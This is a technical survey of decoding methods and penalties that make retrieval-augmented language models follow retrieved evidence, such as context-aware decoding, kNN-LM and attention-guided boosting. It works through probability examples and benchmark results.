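# Decoding methods and penalties that pull generated text toward retrieved evidence

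## How a model can have the evidence and still not follow it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents for a user's question and a language model writes the answer with those documents in its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) describes RAG as a combination of two memories, the knowledge stored in the model's weights during training and a searchable index of Wikipedia outside the model. An operator can correct or extend the index without retraining the model. The retrieved passages are the evidence, which many papers call the "context".

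A model can receive a passage that states the right answer and still give a different answer that its training data favoured. Several families of methods try to prevent this. Some change how the model picks each word, and others change how it is trained, but all of them act on quantities that arise in ordinary text generation.

### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For three candidate tokens with logits 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the powers of e are about 7, 2 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. A decoding rule then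 selects one token, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces a stop token or reaches a length limit.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding the least likely candidates. Temperature is a number T that divides all the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it, but no temperature changes which token is most probable.

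Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step and ranks them by the product of their token probabilities. Suppose two continuations begin with tokens of probability 0.45 and 0.40, and their best next tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first continuation, whose product is 0.225. A beam search of width two selects the second, whose product is 0.36. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search, which performs poorly on open-ended text.

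### Two titles or three

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave Meta's LLaMA model a passage stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, then asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. LLaMA answered "Two", which Shi and colleagues attributed partly to training data that predated the third title. The correct count is still three, because Argentina lost the 2026 final to Spain (PBS News, *PHOTOS*, 2026).

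The table below gives a worked example of this case, using invented probabilities. The prior distribution, p_pri, gives the model's next-token probabilities when the input is the question alone. The evidence-conditioned distribution, p_ctx, gives them when the input also includes the passage. For simplicity, "other" stands for a single token.

| | "two" | "three" | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_pri (question only) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
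| p_ctx (question and passage) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The passage doubles the probability of "three", but greedy decoding still outputs "two", and sampling outputs "three" only 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the lead of "two" from 5 percentage points to 11.

This is a knowledge conflict: the evidence and the model's learned knowledge support different answers. Without the passage, "two" is 3.5 times as likely as "three", so the passage has to multiply the odds of "three" by more than 3.5 to make it the more likely answer. It multiplies them by about 3.1, which leaves "two" slightly ahead. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) distinguishes this situation from one in which retrieved passages contradict one another, and from one in which a model's own training yields different answers to differently worded questions.

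### Why the passage does not bind the output

A standard language model does not mark the retrieved passage as authoritative. The passage enters the context as additional tokens, and the model computes its logits from all the tokens in the context and its weights. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, describe retrieval in current systems as a soft prompt rather than a constraint on generation.

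The competing answers come from two kinds of component in the network. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens, including the passage, to the position where the model predicts the next token. Feed-forward layers add associations learned in training. Both add their output to the same running vector, from which the model computes the logits.

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examined this competition in Llama-2-7B-chat. For each attention head, the researchers measured how closely the generated text matched the parts of the passage the head attended to. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 scored higher on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers changed the predicted distribution more when the response was hallucinated. To test for causation, the researchers added noise to the heads that copy text and amplified the feed-forward layers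 most closely tied to hallucination. Both changes disturbed the model's predictions on truthful responses more than the same treatment of other components. According to their analysis, the heads usually attended to the relevant words, but the model lost the information afterwards.

When a model follows the passage, attention seems to suppress the stored fact early. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) tested models that accept both text and images, using passages that contradicted facts the models demonstrably knew. Blocking attention from the name of a person, building or artwork to the passage shifted the models toward the stored answer. Restoring the feed-forward outputs from a run without the block largely reversed this shift. Models differed greatly in how often they kept to the stored answer. For names given as text, Gemma-3-27B did so in at most 13% of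 cases in any category of fact, while Ministral-3-8B did so in 89% of cases when asked which country a building stands in.

Published failure rates vary widely. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues replaced the answer in each passage with another name and tested question-answering models on the altered text. Models trained on the NewsQA dataset reverted to the original answer up to 75% of the time, and models trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, did so up to 20% of the time. The problem can nearly vanish when the input contains many passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that a model trained on multiple passages answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time on Natural Questions.

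In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) contrasts the older results with a 2024 experiment by Xie and colleagues, in which models accepted fluent contradicting passages about 96% of the time. He attributes the difference to coherence. If only the name is changed in a passage about Germany, the rest still fits Germany, and a model can detect the mismatch. Consistent with this, Fouilhé and colleagues found that replacing a bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the passage's answer in all 31 models they tested. But the two older experiments also used different models, so coherence may not account for the whole difference.

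Jeripity Venkata's own tests cover more recent commercial systems. Given one contradicting sentence and a question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the conversation already contained the model's own earlier answer, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The failure in the World Cup example is therefore no longer typical of strong commercial models that receive a single clear statement. It still occurs in open models, where the result can depend on wording. Fouilhé and colleagues could shift a model's reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more only by rephrasing the question, and the larger models in their set tended to rely on memory more.

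### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if it agrees with the evidence, whether or not the evidence is true, and factual if it agrees with the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction, but also counts following the user's instructions and avoiding self-contradiction as part of faithfulness.

In the World Cup case, the answer "three" is both faithful and correct, since it matches the passage and the historical record. Faithfulness and correctness conflict in an example from Longpre and colleagues, who altered a passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. If a model is asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, "Taiwan" is faithful to this passage but wrong, and the correct answer, "Germany", contradicts it. A method that pulls output toward the evidence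 favours "three" in the first case and "Taiwan" in the second, and it cannot distinguish the cases without a separate judgement about the passage.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Many of the methods need a number for how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) · ln( p(i) / q(i) )

where the sum runs over all tokens i. For the running example,

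KL(p_ctx ‖ p_pri) = 0.45 ln(0.45/0.70) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.20) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.10) ≈ −0.199 + 0.277 + 0.061 = 0.139.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and KL(p_pri ‖ p_ctx) is 0.130. It has no upper limit, and KL(p ‖ q) is infinite if q assigns zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under p.

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both difficulties by comparing each distribution with their average, m:

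JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Here m = (0.575, 0.30, 0.125), the two KL terms are 0.034 and 0.032, and the JS divergence is 0.033. JS divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693. Sun and colleagues used it to measure how much each feed-forward layer changed the predicted distribution.

A small divergence does not guarantee the same answer. Swapping the top two entries of p_ctx, which gives (0.40, 0.45, 0.15), changes the greedy decoding output from "two" to "three", even though the KL divergence between the two versions is only 0.006.

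### How researchers measure faithfulness

The most direct test uses passages whose answer is deliberately false, so a model cannot answer correctly from memory. The standard dataset is NQ-Swap, which Longpre and colleagues built from Natural Questions. They selected questions whose answer is a named entity and replaced every mention of that entity in the supporting document with another of the same type. The usual score is exact match, the share of outputs identical to the substituted answer. This is strict, since "three titles" would score zero where the reference is "three". The passages are also imperfect, as human graders found the intended answer in 82% of swapped examples, compared with 91% of the originals.

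Shi and colleagues measured exact match on NQ-Swap under ordinary greedy decoding. LLaMA-30B scored 9.6%, and FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, scored 73.0%. Memory explains only part of LLaMA's low score, because the same model reached 23.8% on the unaltered documents. To separate memory from other errors, Longpre and colleagues also report a memorization ratio, which is the number of original answers divided by the total of original and substituted answers. If a model returns 20 original answers, 50 substituted ones and 30 of neither kind, the 30 are excluded and the ratio is 20/70, or 0.29.

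Longer outputs need to be scored in units smaller than the whole answer. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the fraction that a chosen source supports. A biography with eight supported facts out of ten scores 0.8. The paper used Wikipedia as its source, so the score measures factuality to the extent that Wikipedia is right. If the source is the retrieved passages instead, the score measures faithfulness to them. FActScore measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

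Where a model cites its passages, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, compute two further figures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that meet two conditions: the statement has full support, and the citation either supports it alone or is needed for that full support. For example, an answer might contain two statements. The first cites passages A and B, but A fully supports it alone and B adds nothing. The second cites only passage C, which does not support it. Recall is then 1/2 and precision 1/3.

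Both figures depend on an entailment check, in which a separate model predicts whether the passage implies the generated statement. Tamo and colleagues compute a score by subtracting the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment. A statement with 0.80 for entailment and 0.05 for contradiction scores 0.75, above their threshold of 0.5 for "grounded".

Such checks catch correct answers that lack support. When Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer ambiguous factual questions without passages and attached citations afterwards, correctness fell only slightly, from 40.4 to 38.3, but citation recall fell from 73.6 to 26.7. However, the checks cannot show whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's memory, because an answer from memory also passes if the passage agrees with it.

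### Where a pull can act

A method can change the token scores directly. In the running example, adding 0.2 to the logit of "three" after the passage has had its effect puts it ahead, at 0.45 against 0.41. A method can also work with whole distributions. Context-aware decoding compares p_ctx with p_pri at every step, and some training losses penalise a model when its distribution strays from one computed with the evidence. Other losses compare vector representations instead of probabilities. These are lists of numbers that encode the meaning of a text, and the penalty grows as the vector of the generated text moves away from that of the evidence. Finally, a method can wait until a span or answer is finished, then use a checker to compare it with the passages and accept it, reject it or send it back for revision.

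## Raising the scores of tokens that the evidence supports

The most direct way to pull an answer toward the evidence is to change the language model's token scores at each step without changing the model itself. Some methods mix the model's probabilities with a second distribution built from stored text. Others add a bonus to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. Unlike hard copying constraints, both approaches leave every token possible. Neither trains the model to combine an evidence vector with its internal state.

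### Nearest-neighbour language models

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM. They ran a trained model once over a text collection and stored a key and a value for every position. The key is the vector the model computes for the text so far, and the value is the token that came next. During generation, a search finds the k stored keys closest to the vector of the current text, and their values vote on the next token:

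p_kNN(y) ∝ Σ exp(−d_i), summed over the neighbours i whose stored token is y

Here d_i is the squared distance between the two vectors. The final distribution is a mixture with weight λ:

p(y) = λ · p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y)

Suppose the search returns two neighbours whose next token is "three", at distances 1 and 2, and one whose next token is "two", at distance 2. Their votes are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.135, so p_kNN is 0.79 for "three" and 0.21 for "two". If the model's distribution is p_ctx from the World Cup example and λ = 0.25, the probability of "three" rises from 0.40 to 0.50 and that of "two" falls from 0.45 to 0.39.

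Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text. A perplexity of 16 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. On Wikipedia text, the mixture lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training. A model trained on Wikipedia and tested on novels improved more, from 34.84 to 20.47, when the datastore held books. The method helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts.

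Retrieval improved prediction but did not lead to better writing. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) reports that retrieval cut the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model from 14.8 to 12.6, but improved the prediction of only 42% of tokens. Three professional editors compared continuations written with and without retrieval and preferred those without it 51% of the time. The neighbour distribution also became noisier faster than the model's distribution as the text got longer, possibly because the search relied more and more on generated text.

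A related weakness is in answering questions that combine several facts. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) describes a question about an actor who appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*. The search returned actors from *Stargate SG-1* only, because they fitted the immediate wording. When Geng and colleagues ensured that the correct token was always among the neighbours, accuracy on HotpotQA, a dataset of such multi-step questions, rose from 25.1% to 49.9%, but half the answers were still wrong.

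The datastore is also large. *MLP Memory* (2025) reports a size of nearly 500 GB for the 103 million tokens of WikiText-103, even with a small model. *MLP Memory*, *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) and *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) all replace the search with a trained network that approximates its output. This saves storage and time, but an operator can no longer correct the memory by editing a document.

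The same voting scheme works on a single retrieved passage. *CoCoLex* (T.Y.S.S, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2025) builds the neighbour distribution from positions in the passage already in the model's input, so it proposes only words the passage contains. The model's weight in the mixture is exp(−H), where H is the entropy of its distribution, a measure of uncertainty, scaled to run from 0 to 1. This weight falls from 100% when the model is fully certain to 37% when it is fully uncertain. On five legal datasets, the method beat context-aware decoding (CAD) on faithfulness and correctness overall, with larger gains on long answers.

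### Stored logits and token graphs

A kNN-LM stores only the token that came next, and discards the model's scores for all the others. Retrieval-Augmented Decoding (RAD), which Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025) describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, keeps the full set of logits. The method slides a window of eight tokens over a small set of verified answers. For each window it stores an embedding and the logits the model produced at that point. Ten answers yield about 300 such pairs. During generation, RAD embeds the last eight tokens, selects the stored windows with a cosine similarity above a threshold of about 0.7, and averages their logits, weighted by similarity. It then adds the average to the model's own:

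final logits = model logits + α · averaged logits

If no window passes the threshold, the model's logits stand unchanged.

The main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, as judged by another language model. RAD raised this score by 2.2 to 2.3 points on three models and by 5.0 points on Gemma-2-9B. It changed almost no tokens in the half of steps where Qwen2.5-7B was most certain, but changed 37% of them in the least certain quarter.

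Part of the gain came from windows that matched the current text exactly. Without them, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 54.6 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for greedy decoding. Examples from another dataset could also lower scores. With TruthfulQA answers in the store, Qwen2.5-3B scored 48.4 on the factual questions of WikiQA, down from 50.4 with greedy decoding.

*GRAD* (Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reduces the store to a graph of token pairs. The method runs the model over a small corpus once. Each time token v follows token u, it adds the model's logit for v to the weight of the edge from u to v. During generation, if u is the last token so far, every v receives the weight of its edge from u, or zero if the corpus never contained the pair. GRAD rescales these weights, multiplies them by a strength α and adds them to the model's logits.

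The stated purpose of the rescaling is to bring the graph weights to the same scale as the model's logits. That requires multiplying them by the largest model logit and dividing by the largest graph weight, but the published formula inverts this ratio, so the scale used in the experiments is uncertain.

The lookup uses only one token of context, so after "in" the graph gives the same continuations for every question. In the experiments, the corpus was the first 100 question-and-answer examples of each benchmark, not passages retrieved for each question.

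That choice makes the largest reported gain harder to interpret. GRAD raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 39.8% to 49.5% on a part of the FaithEval benchmark where the passages lack the answer. In the published examples, the expected reply is just the word "unknown". A graph built from 100 examples of the same task can supply that word even if the model reads the passage no better. In one case, the question asks which of Ernest Cline's novels Steven Spielberg will adapt, and the passage names the novels but mentions no film. Greedy decoding produced "Ready Player One", which is true, and GRAD produced "unknown", which the benchmark marks as correct.

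Results on PreciseWikiQA, a set of short factual questions, are less open to this objection. With Llama-3.2-3B, correct answers rose from 20.5% to 27.4% and the hallucination rate fell from 79.1% to 70.5%, while refusals rose from 2.1% to 7.1%. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals rose by 10.2 points and correct answers by only 0.7 points. The strength α also has to be chosen carefully, since the combined score of Qwen2.5-3B on WikiQA was 57.4 under greedy decoding, 59.6 at α = 0.1 and 11.9 at α = 2.

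### A bonus for words in the passage

Context-Fidelity Boosting (CFB) adds a bonus Δ to the logit of each token that occurs in the passage accompanying the question and leaves all other logits unchanged. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) adapted it from text watermarking, which nudges a model toward a secret list of tokens so that software can later recognise its output. CFB uses the passage's tokens in place of the secret list.

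The static version gives every listed token the same bonus, δ. This multiplies its odds against any unlisted token by e^δ. Suppose the World Cup passage contained the word "three" but not "two", and take δ = 1:

| | "two" | "three" | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the bonus | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| multiplied by e^δ where listed | 0.45 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| after rescaling to sum to 1 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

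Any bonus above ln(0.45/0.40), or about 0.12, would have put "three" ahead. But if the model gave "two" a probability of 0.95 and "three" 0.01, the bonus would have to exceed ln 95, or about 4.6. A bonus that large also raises the probability of every other word in the passage at least 95-fold relative to words outside it, even if the word doesn't help answer the question.

The context-aware version sets the bonus by how much the passage changes the model's prediction:

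Δ = δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min) · D

D is the JS divergence between p_ctx and p_pri, computed with base-2 logarithms so that it runs from 0 to 1. In the running example D is 0.048, so with illustrative limits of 1 and 5 the bonus is 1.19, close to the minimum. One difficulty with the rule is that D measures how far the passage has already moved the model, so the bonus is smallest when the model ignores the passage. The published algorithm also computes D only once per question, before generation begins. On the question-answering tests, the static and context-aware versions scored within 0.1 points of each other for every model.

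The token-aware version divides the bonus unequally. At each step it gives every listed token w a relevance score:

r(w) = 0.6 · a(w) + 0.4 · s(w)

Here a(w) is the attention the model currently pays to all occurrences of w in the passage, and s(w) is the average cosine similarity between the embedding of w and those of the passage's tokens. The bonus is then

Δ(w) = (δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min) · D) · r(w) / r̄

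where r̄ is the average relevance of the listed tokens. A token of average relevance therefore receives the context-aware bonus, and one with twice the average receives double.

Removing the similarity term cut overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L) from 35.8 to 4.5 for Llama-3-8B. The division by the average probably explains the drop. If a passage has 200 distinct tokens and all the attention falls on one of them, attention alone would multiply that token's bonus by 200. With a similarity of 0.1 for every token, the multiplier falls to about 15.

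Zhang and colleagues compared CFB with CAD and AdaCAD, a version of CAD that adjusts its strength at each step. They used two summarisation datasets and two question-answering datasets. The latter are NQ-Synth, in which the passage agrees with what the model learned, and NQ-Swap, in which the passage contradicts it. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B, in that order.

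| Method | NQ-Synth (agreement) | NQ-Swap (conflict) |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | 48.2 / 47.9 / 66.8 | 50.1 / 44.9 / 58.5 |
| AdaCAD | 48.3 / 39.7 / 48.4 | 73.8 / 74.2 / 86.5 |
| Static CFB | 56.6 / 56.0 / 73.1 | 36.1 / 26.0 / 34.9 |
| Token-aware CFB | 60.1 / 64.0 / 73.4 | 35.7 / 11.1 / 32.4 |

CFB does better when the passage agrees with the model's memory, and much worse when they conflict. This fits how the bonus works. It raises the score of the passage's answer but doesn't lower the score of the remembered one, so a strongly remembered answer still scores higher. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to make models follow evidence, because such a method is most needed when the evidence and memory conflict.

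Summarisation suits the method better. On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries, Llama-3-8B scored 66.9 for factual consistency with the context-aware version and 45.8 with CAD. The main results omit ordinary decoding, so they do not show how much any version improves on the unmodified model. Human annotators rated the faithfulness of the token-aware version at 4.31 out of 5, against 4.03 for AdaCAD. These ratings pool news summaries with NQ-Swap answers, so they do not show the contrast between the two tasks. The token-aware version is also slow, taking 10.4 seconds per news summary compared with 1.4 for the static version.

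### Attention as a sign of use

A fixed bonus treats all the words of a passage alike, although usually only a few matter at any given step. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, looked for a signal of which words the model was using. When a model answered wrongly despite having the passage, it ranked the first token of the correct answer second to fourth in 43% of cases and within the top ten in 66%, so a small increase in the right token's score could correct many errors.

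Their signal is the attention ratio. For each attention head, it divides the attention paid to one passage token by the attention paid to the whole passage:

ratio(j) = attention to token j / total attention to the passage

If a head puts 0.06 of its attention on "2022" and 0.20 on the whole passage, the ratio is 0.3. Dividing by the passage total removes the effect of attention that goes to the question or to formatting.

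Huang and colleagues collected questions that a model answered wrongly without the passage and correctly with it. They trained a logistic regression classifier to recognise the tokens of the correct answer from the ratios of all the heads. On datasets it was not trained on, the classifier ranked an answer token above an ordinary passage token more than 99% of the time.

Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding (DAGCD) applies this classifier during generation, using the ten most informative heads and only 100 training examples. The steps are as follows:

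1. The classifier marks the passage tokens in use at the current step.
2. Each marked token receives a weighted average of its attention ratios, and all others receive zero.
3. The method converts these position scores into a distribution U over the vocabulary, and keeps only the tokens that the model already ranks in its top ten.
4. It adds U to the model's probabilities, P, scaled by a strength α and by the model's uncertainty H, which is its entropy divided by the maximum possible:

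new score = P + α · H · U

In the World Cup example, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is ln 32,000, or about 10.4. The entropy of p_ctx is 1.01, so H is about 0.097. If all the detected use falls on "three" and α is 2, the score of "three" rises by 0.19 to 0.59 and overtakes "two" at 0.45. If the model instead gives "two" 0.95, "three" 0.01 and one other token 0.04, H falls to about 0.022 and the addition to 0.04, which is far too little to change the answer.

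Gains were larger for base models than for chat models. Averaged over seven datasets, exact match rose from 46.6% to 59.5% for the base Mistral-7B and from 43.1% to 49.3% for the base LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 57.8% to 58.4% for the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the lower uncertainty of models after instruction tuning. On NQ-Swap, the base Mistral-7B improved from 39.8% to 69.5%, so the method can override memorized information when the model is not too confident in it. The passage contained the expected answer in all these tests, and Huang and colleagues leave misleading or noisy passages as an open problem.

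*HAVE* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) refines the attention signal and keeps the same final formula. It recomputes the weight of each attention head for every input, whereas DAGCD uses fixed weights. It also multiplies a token's attention by the length of its value vector, because attention only sets the share of that vector the head transmits, and a short vector has little effect even with a large share. A token with attention 0.6 and length 0.1 scores 0.06, while one with attention 0.2 and length 1 scores 0.20. HAVE ignores special and whitespace tokens, which often attract attention without carrying information.

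Tong and colleagues report that HAVE had the best exact match in 11 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. Its margins over DAGCD are small, between 0.3 and 1.7 points on four datasets, and it did worse than DAGCD on SearchQA with all three models, by up to 2.3 points. They took the DAGCD scores from the earlier paper rather than rerunning the method, so the smallest differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

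Raising a token's score at one step can also affect later steps. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) proposes a mechanism based on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it. Once the model has copied the first token of a phrase from the passage, these heads raise the score of the second. A single bonus may therefore be enough to make the model copy a whole name or date, but it can just as easily start the wrong phrase if it is applied to the wrong token.

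### Negation, competing dates and paraphrase

A static bonus for words in the passage can make the answer contradict the passage. For example, suppose the passage reads "The agency has not approved the drug", the answer begins "The drug was", and the model gives "rejected" 0.50, "approved" 0.30 and other words outside the passage 0.20. Because only "approved" appears in the passage, a bonus of 1 raises it to 0.54 and lowers "rejected" to 0.33. If the model is choosing between "not" and "approved", the bonus leaves their relative odds unchanged because both words are in the passage. Attention does not reliably solve the problem, because a model may attend strongly to "approved" even when it interprets the sentence correctly. The benchmarks used by Zhang and colleagues do not score negated statements separately.

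A static bonus also doesn't help the model choose between two dates in the same passage. If a company "was founded in 1998 and went public in 2012", and the question asks when it went public, the bonus multiplies the odds of both years by the same factor, so the model still prefers whichever year it preferred before. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage gives the length of the Great Wall of China as 21,196 kilometres and the earlier estimate as 8,850, and the question asks for both. Greedy decoding answered 8,850, while CFB gave both figures correctly. Because the question asked for both, the example does not test whether CFB can select one figure and leave out the other. The attention-based methods score each position separately, so they can favour 2012 in the company example if the relevant heads attend to it.

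Both approaches handle paraphrase poorly. DAGCD gives zero to any token absent from the passage, and HAVE also builds its scores from passage tokens. The similarity term in CFB does not help, because it only divides the bonus among words already on the list. RAD and kNN-LM can promote a word the passage lacks, but only if their store contains a similar context followed by that word.

The World Cup question is such a case, because the passage gives the winning years but not the word "three". A bonus for passage words would raise the scores of the years but leave "three" scored below "two". The passage did make "three" more likely, but this shows only when predictions made with and without the passage are compared.

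## Comparing predictions made with and without the evidence

Context-aware decoding (CAD), introduced by Shi and colleagues in May 2023, compares the model's predictions with and without the retrieved passage at every step of generation. It favours any token that the passage made more likely, even one the passage does not contain. The method requires access to the model's logits but no training.

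### From two predictions to one rule

At each step, the program runs the model twice. The first run uses the passage, the question and the answer so far, and produces the prediction p_ctx. The second run leaves out the passage and produces p_pri. The program combines the two predictions, selects one token and appends it to both inputs, so both runs continue the same answer. If the answer so far is "Argentina has won", p_pri is the model's prediction for the next token in that sentence, even if the model would have started a different sentence without the passage.

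CAD measures the passage's effect on a token y by their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(y) = ln( p_ctx(y) / p_pri(y) )

PMI is positive if the passage made the token more likely, negative if it made it less likely, and zero if it changed nothing. In the World Cup example it is −0.44 for "two", 0.69 for "three" and 0.41 for "other". CAD multiplies p_ctx by the ratio inside the logarithm, raised to a strength α:

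p_CAD(y) ∝ p_ctx(y) · ( p_ctx(y) / p_pri(y) )^α

The logarithm of the right-hand side is (1 + α) ln p_ctx(y) − α ln p_pri(y). Each log probability equals the token's logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that step. The softmax ignores such constants, so the rule can use the logits directly:

p_CAD = softmax[ (1 + α) · logit_ctx − α · logit_pri ]

With α = 0 this is ordinary decoding. The table applies the rule to the World Cup example.

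| | "two" | "three" | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_pri | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| p_ctx | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| p_ctx / p_pri | 0.64 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| CAD, α = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.17 |

"Three" now has the highest probability, and would at any α above about 0.10. The passage multiplies the odds of "three" against "two" by about 3.1, and CAD in effect applies that factor 1 + α times. At α = 1, the odds are 0.29 without the passage, 0.89 with it and 2.8 under CAD. CAD extrapolates, since its result lies beyond p_ctx on the side away from p_pri. Interpolation would not put "three" ahead, because "two" is more probable in both distributions and so in any mixture of them. The CAD rule is also the solution to an optimisation problem that rewards PMI and penalises KL divergence from p_ctx.

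CAD can overturn a strongly memorized answer only if the passage shifts the odds far enough. Suppose the passage changes the probability of "two" from 0.989 to 0.95, "three" from 0.001 to 0.01, and an unrelated token from 0.010 to 0.04. At α = 1, "two" still leads by a wide margin. At α = 2, "three" leads "two" by 0.40 to 0.35, but the unrelated token has risen to 0.25.

Shi and colleagues point out that if the passage has no effect on the prediction, CAD leaves p_ctx unchanged because every ratio is 1. But even an irrelevant passage usually shifts the probabilities somewhat, and CAD amplifies those shifts too.

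*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) reports that CAD takes twice as much computation as ordinary generation because the model runs twice per token. But the extra run omits the passage, so the overhead is smaller when the passage is long and the answer is short. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that CAD used 1.18 times as many tokens as ordinary generation on short-answer tasks and took 1.32 times as long.

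### The original experiments

Shi and colleagues tested two sizes each of OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5, from about 3 to 30 billion parameters. They set α to 0.5 for summarisation and to 1 for question answering and other tests of knowledge conflict. The models have long been superseded, and the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows scores for two of the larger models under ordinary decoding and under CAD.

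| Test | LLaMA-30B | FLAN-T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, exact match | 9.6 → 37.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 23.8 → 34.0 | 85.5 → 82.5 |
| MemoTrap, exact match | 25.8 → 50.6 | 82.0 → 88.7 |
| CNN-DM, ROUGE-L | 25.8 → 31.8 | 25.4 → 27.1 |
| CNN-DM, FactKB | 76.8 → 87.8 | 90.4 → 93.1 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | 18.7 → 22.0 | 19.4 → 20.0 |
| XSum, FactKB | 47.7 → 66.4 | 29.8 → 35.0 |

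In MemoTrap, the model is told to finish a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar ending, such as "early" after "Better late than". The instruction serves as the evidence in place of a passage. In this example, ordinary decoding produced "never" and context-aware decoding produced "early". CNN-DM is a news summarisation dataset like XSum. FactKB is a trained model that scores how consistent a summary is with its article.

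Models usually score lower when a passage contradicts what they learned in training, but with CAD, LLaMA-30B scored slightly higher on NQ-Swap's altered passages than on the originals. This suggests that memory was no longer the main source of its errors. Across seven sizes of OPT, CAD's gains on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap grew with model size, which Shi and colleagues took as a sign that larger models rely more on what they learned in training.

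FLAN-T5 already followed the passages well and gained little from CAD on NQ-Swap. On the unaltered Natural Questions, its smaller version lost 1.5 points and its larger version lost 3.0. Shi and colleagues attributed these losses to FLAN-T5 having been trained on Natural Questions. Later tests found that CAD can also reduce other models' accuracy, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

The summarisation gains are harder to interpret because the baseline was random sampling. Without the article, the model has little basis for predicting a summary, so p_pri is fairly flat. CAD then behaves much like sampling from p_ctx at a temperature of 1/(1 + α), or 0.67 at α = 0.5. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from sampling less randomly rather than from the contrast with p_pri, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. The question-answering tests used greedy decoding,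 which temperature does not affect.

### Relatives in image and text generation

Image generators use almost the same formula. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a label or a description. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had the network estimate the noise ε in the current image z twice, once with the label c and once with an empty label:

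ε_guided = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

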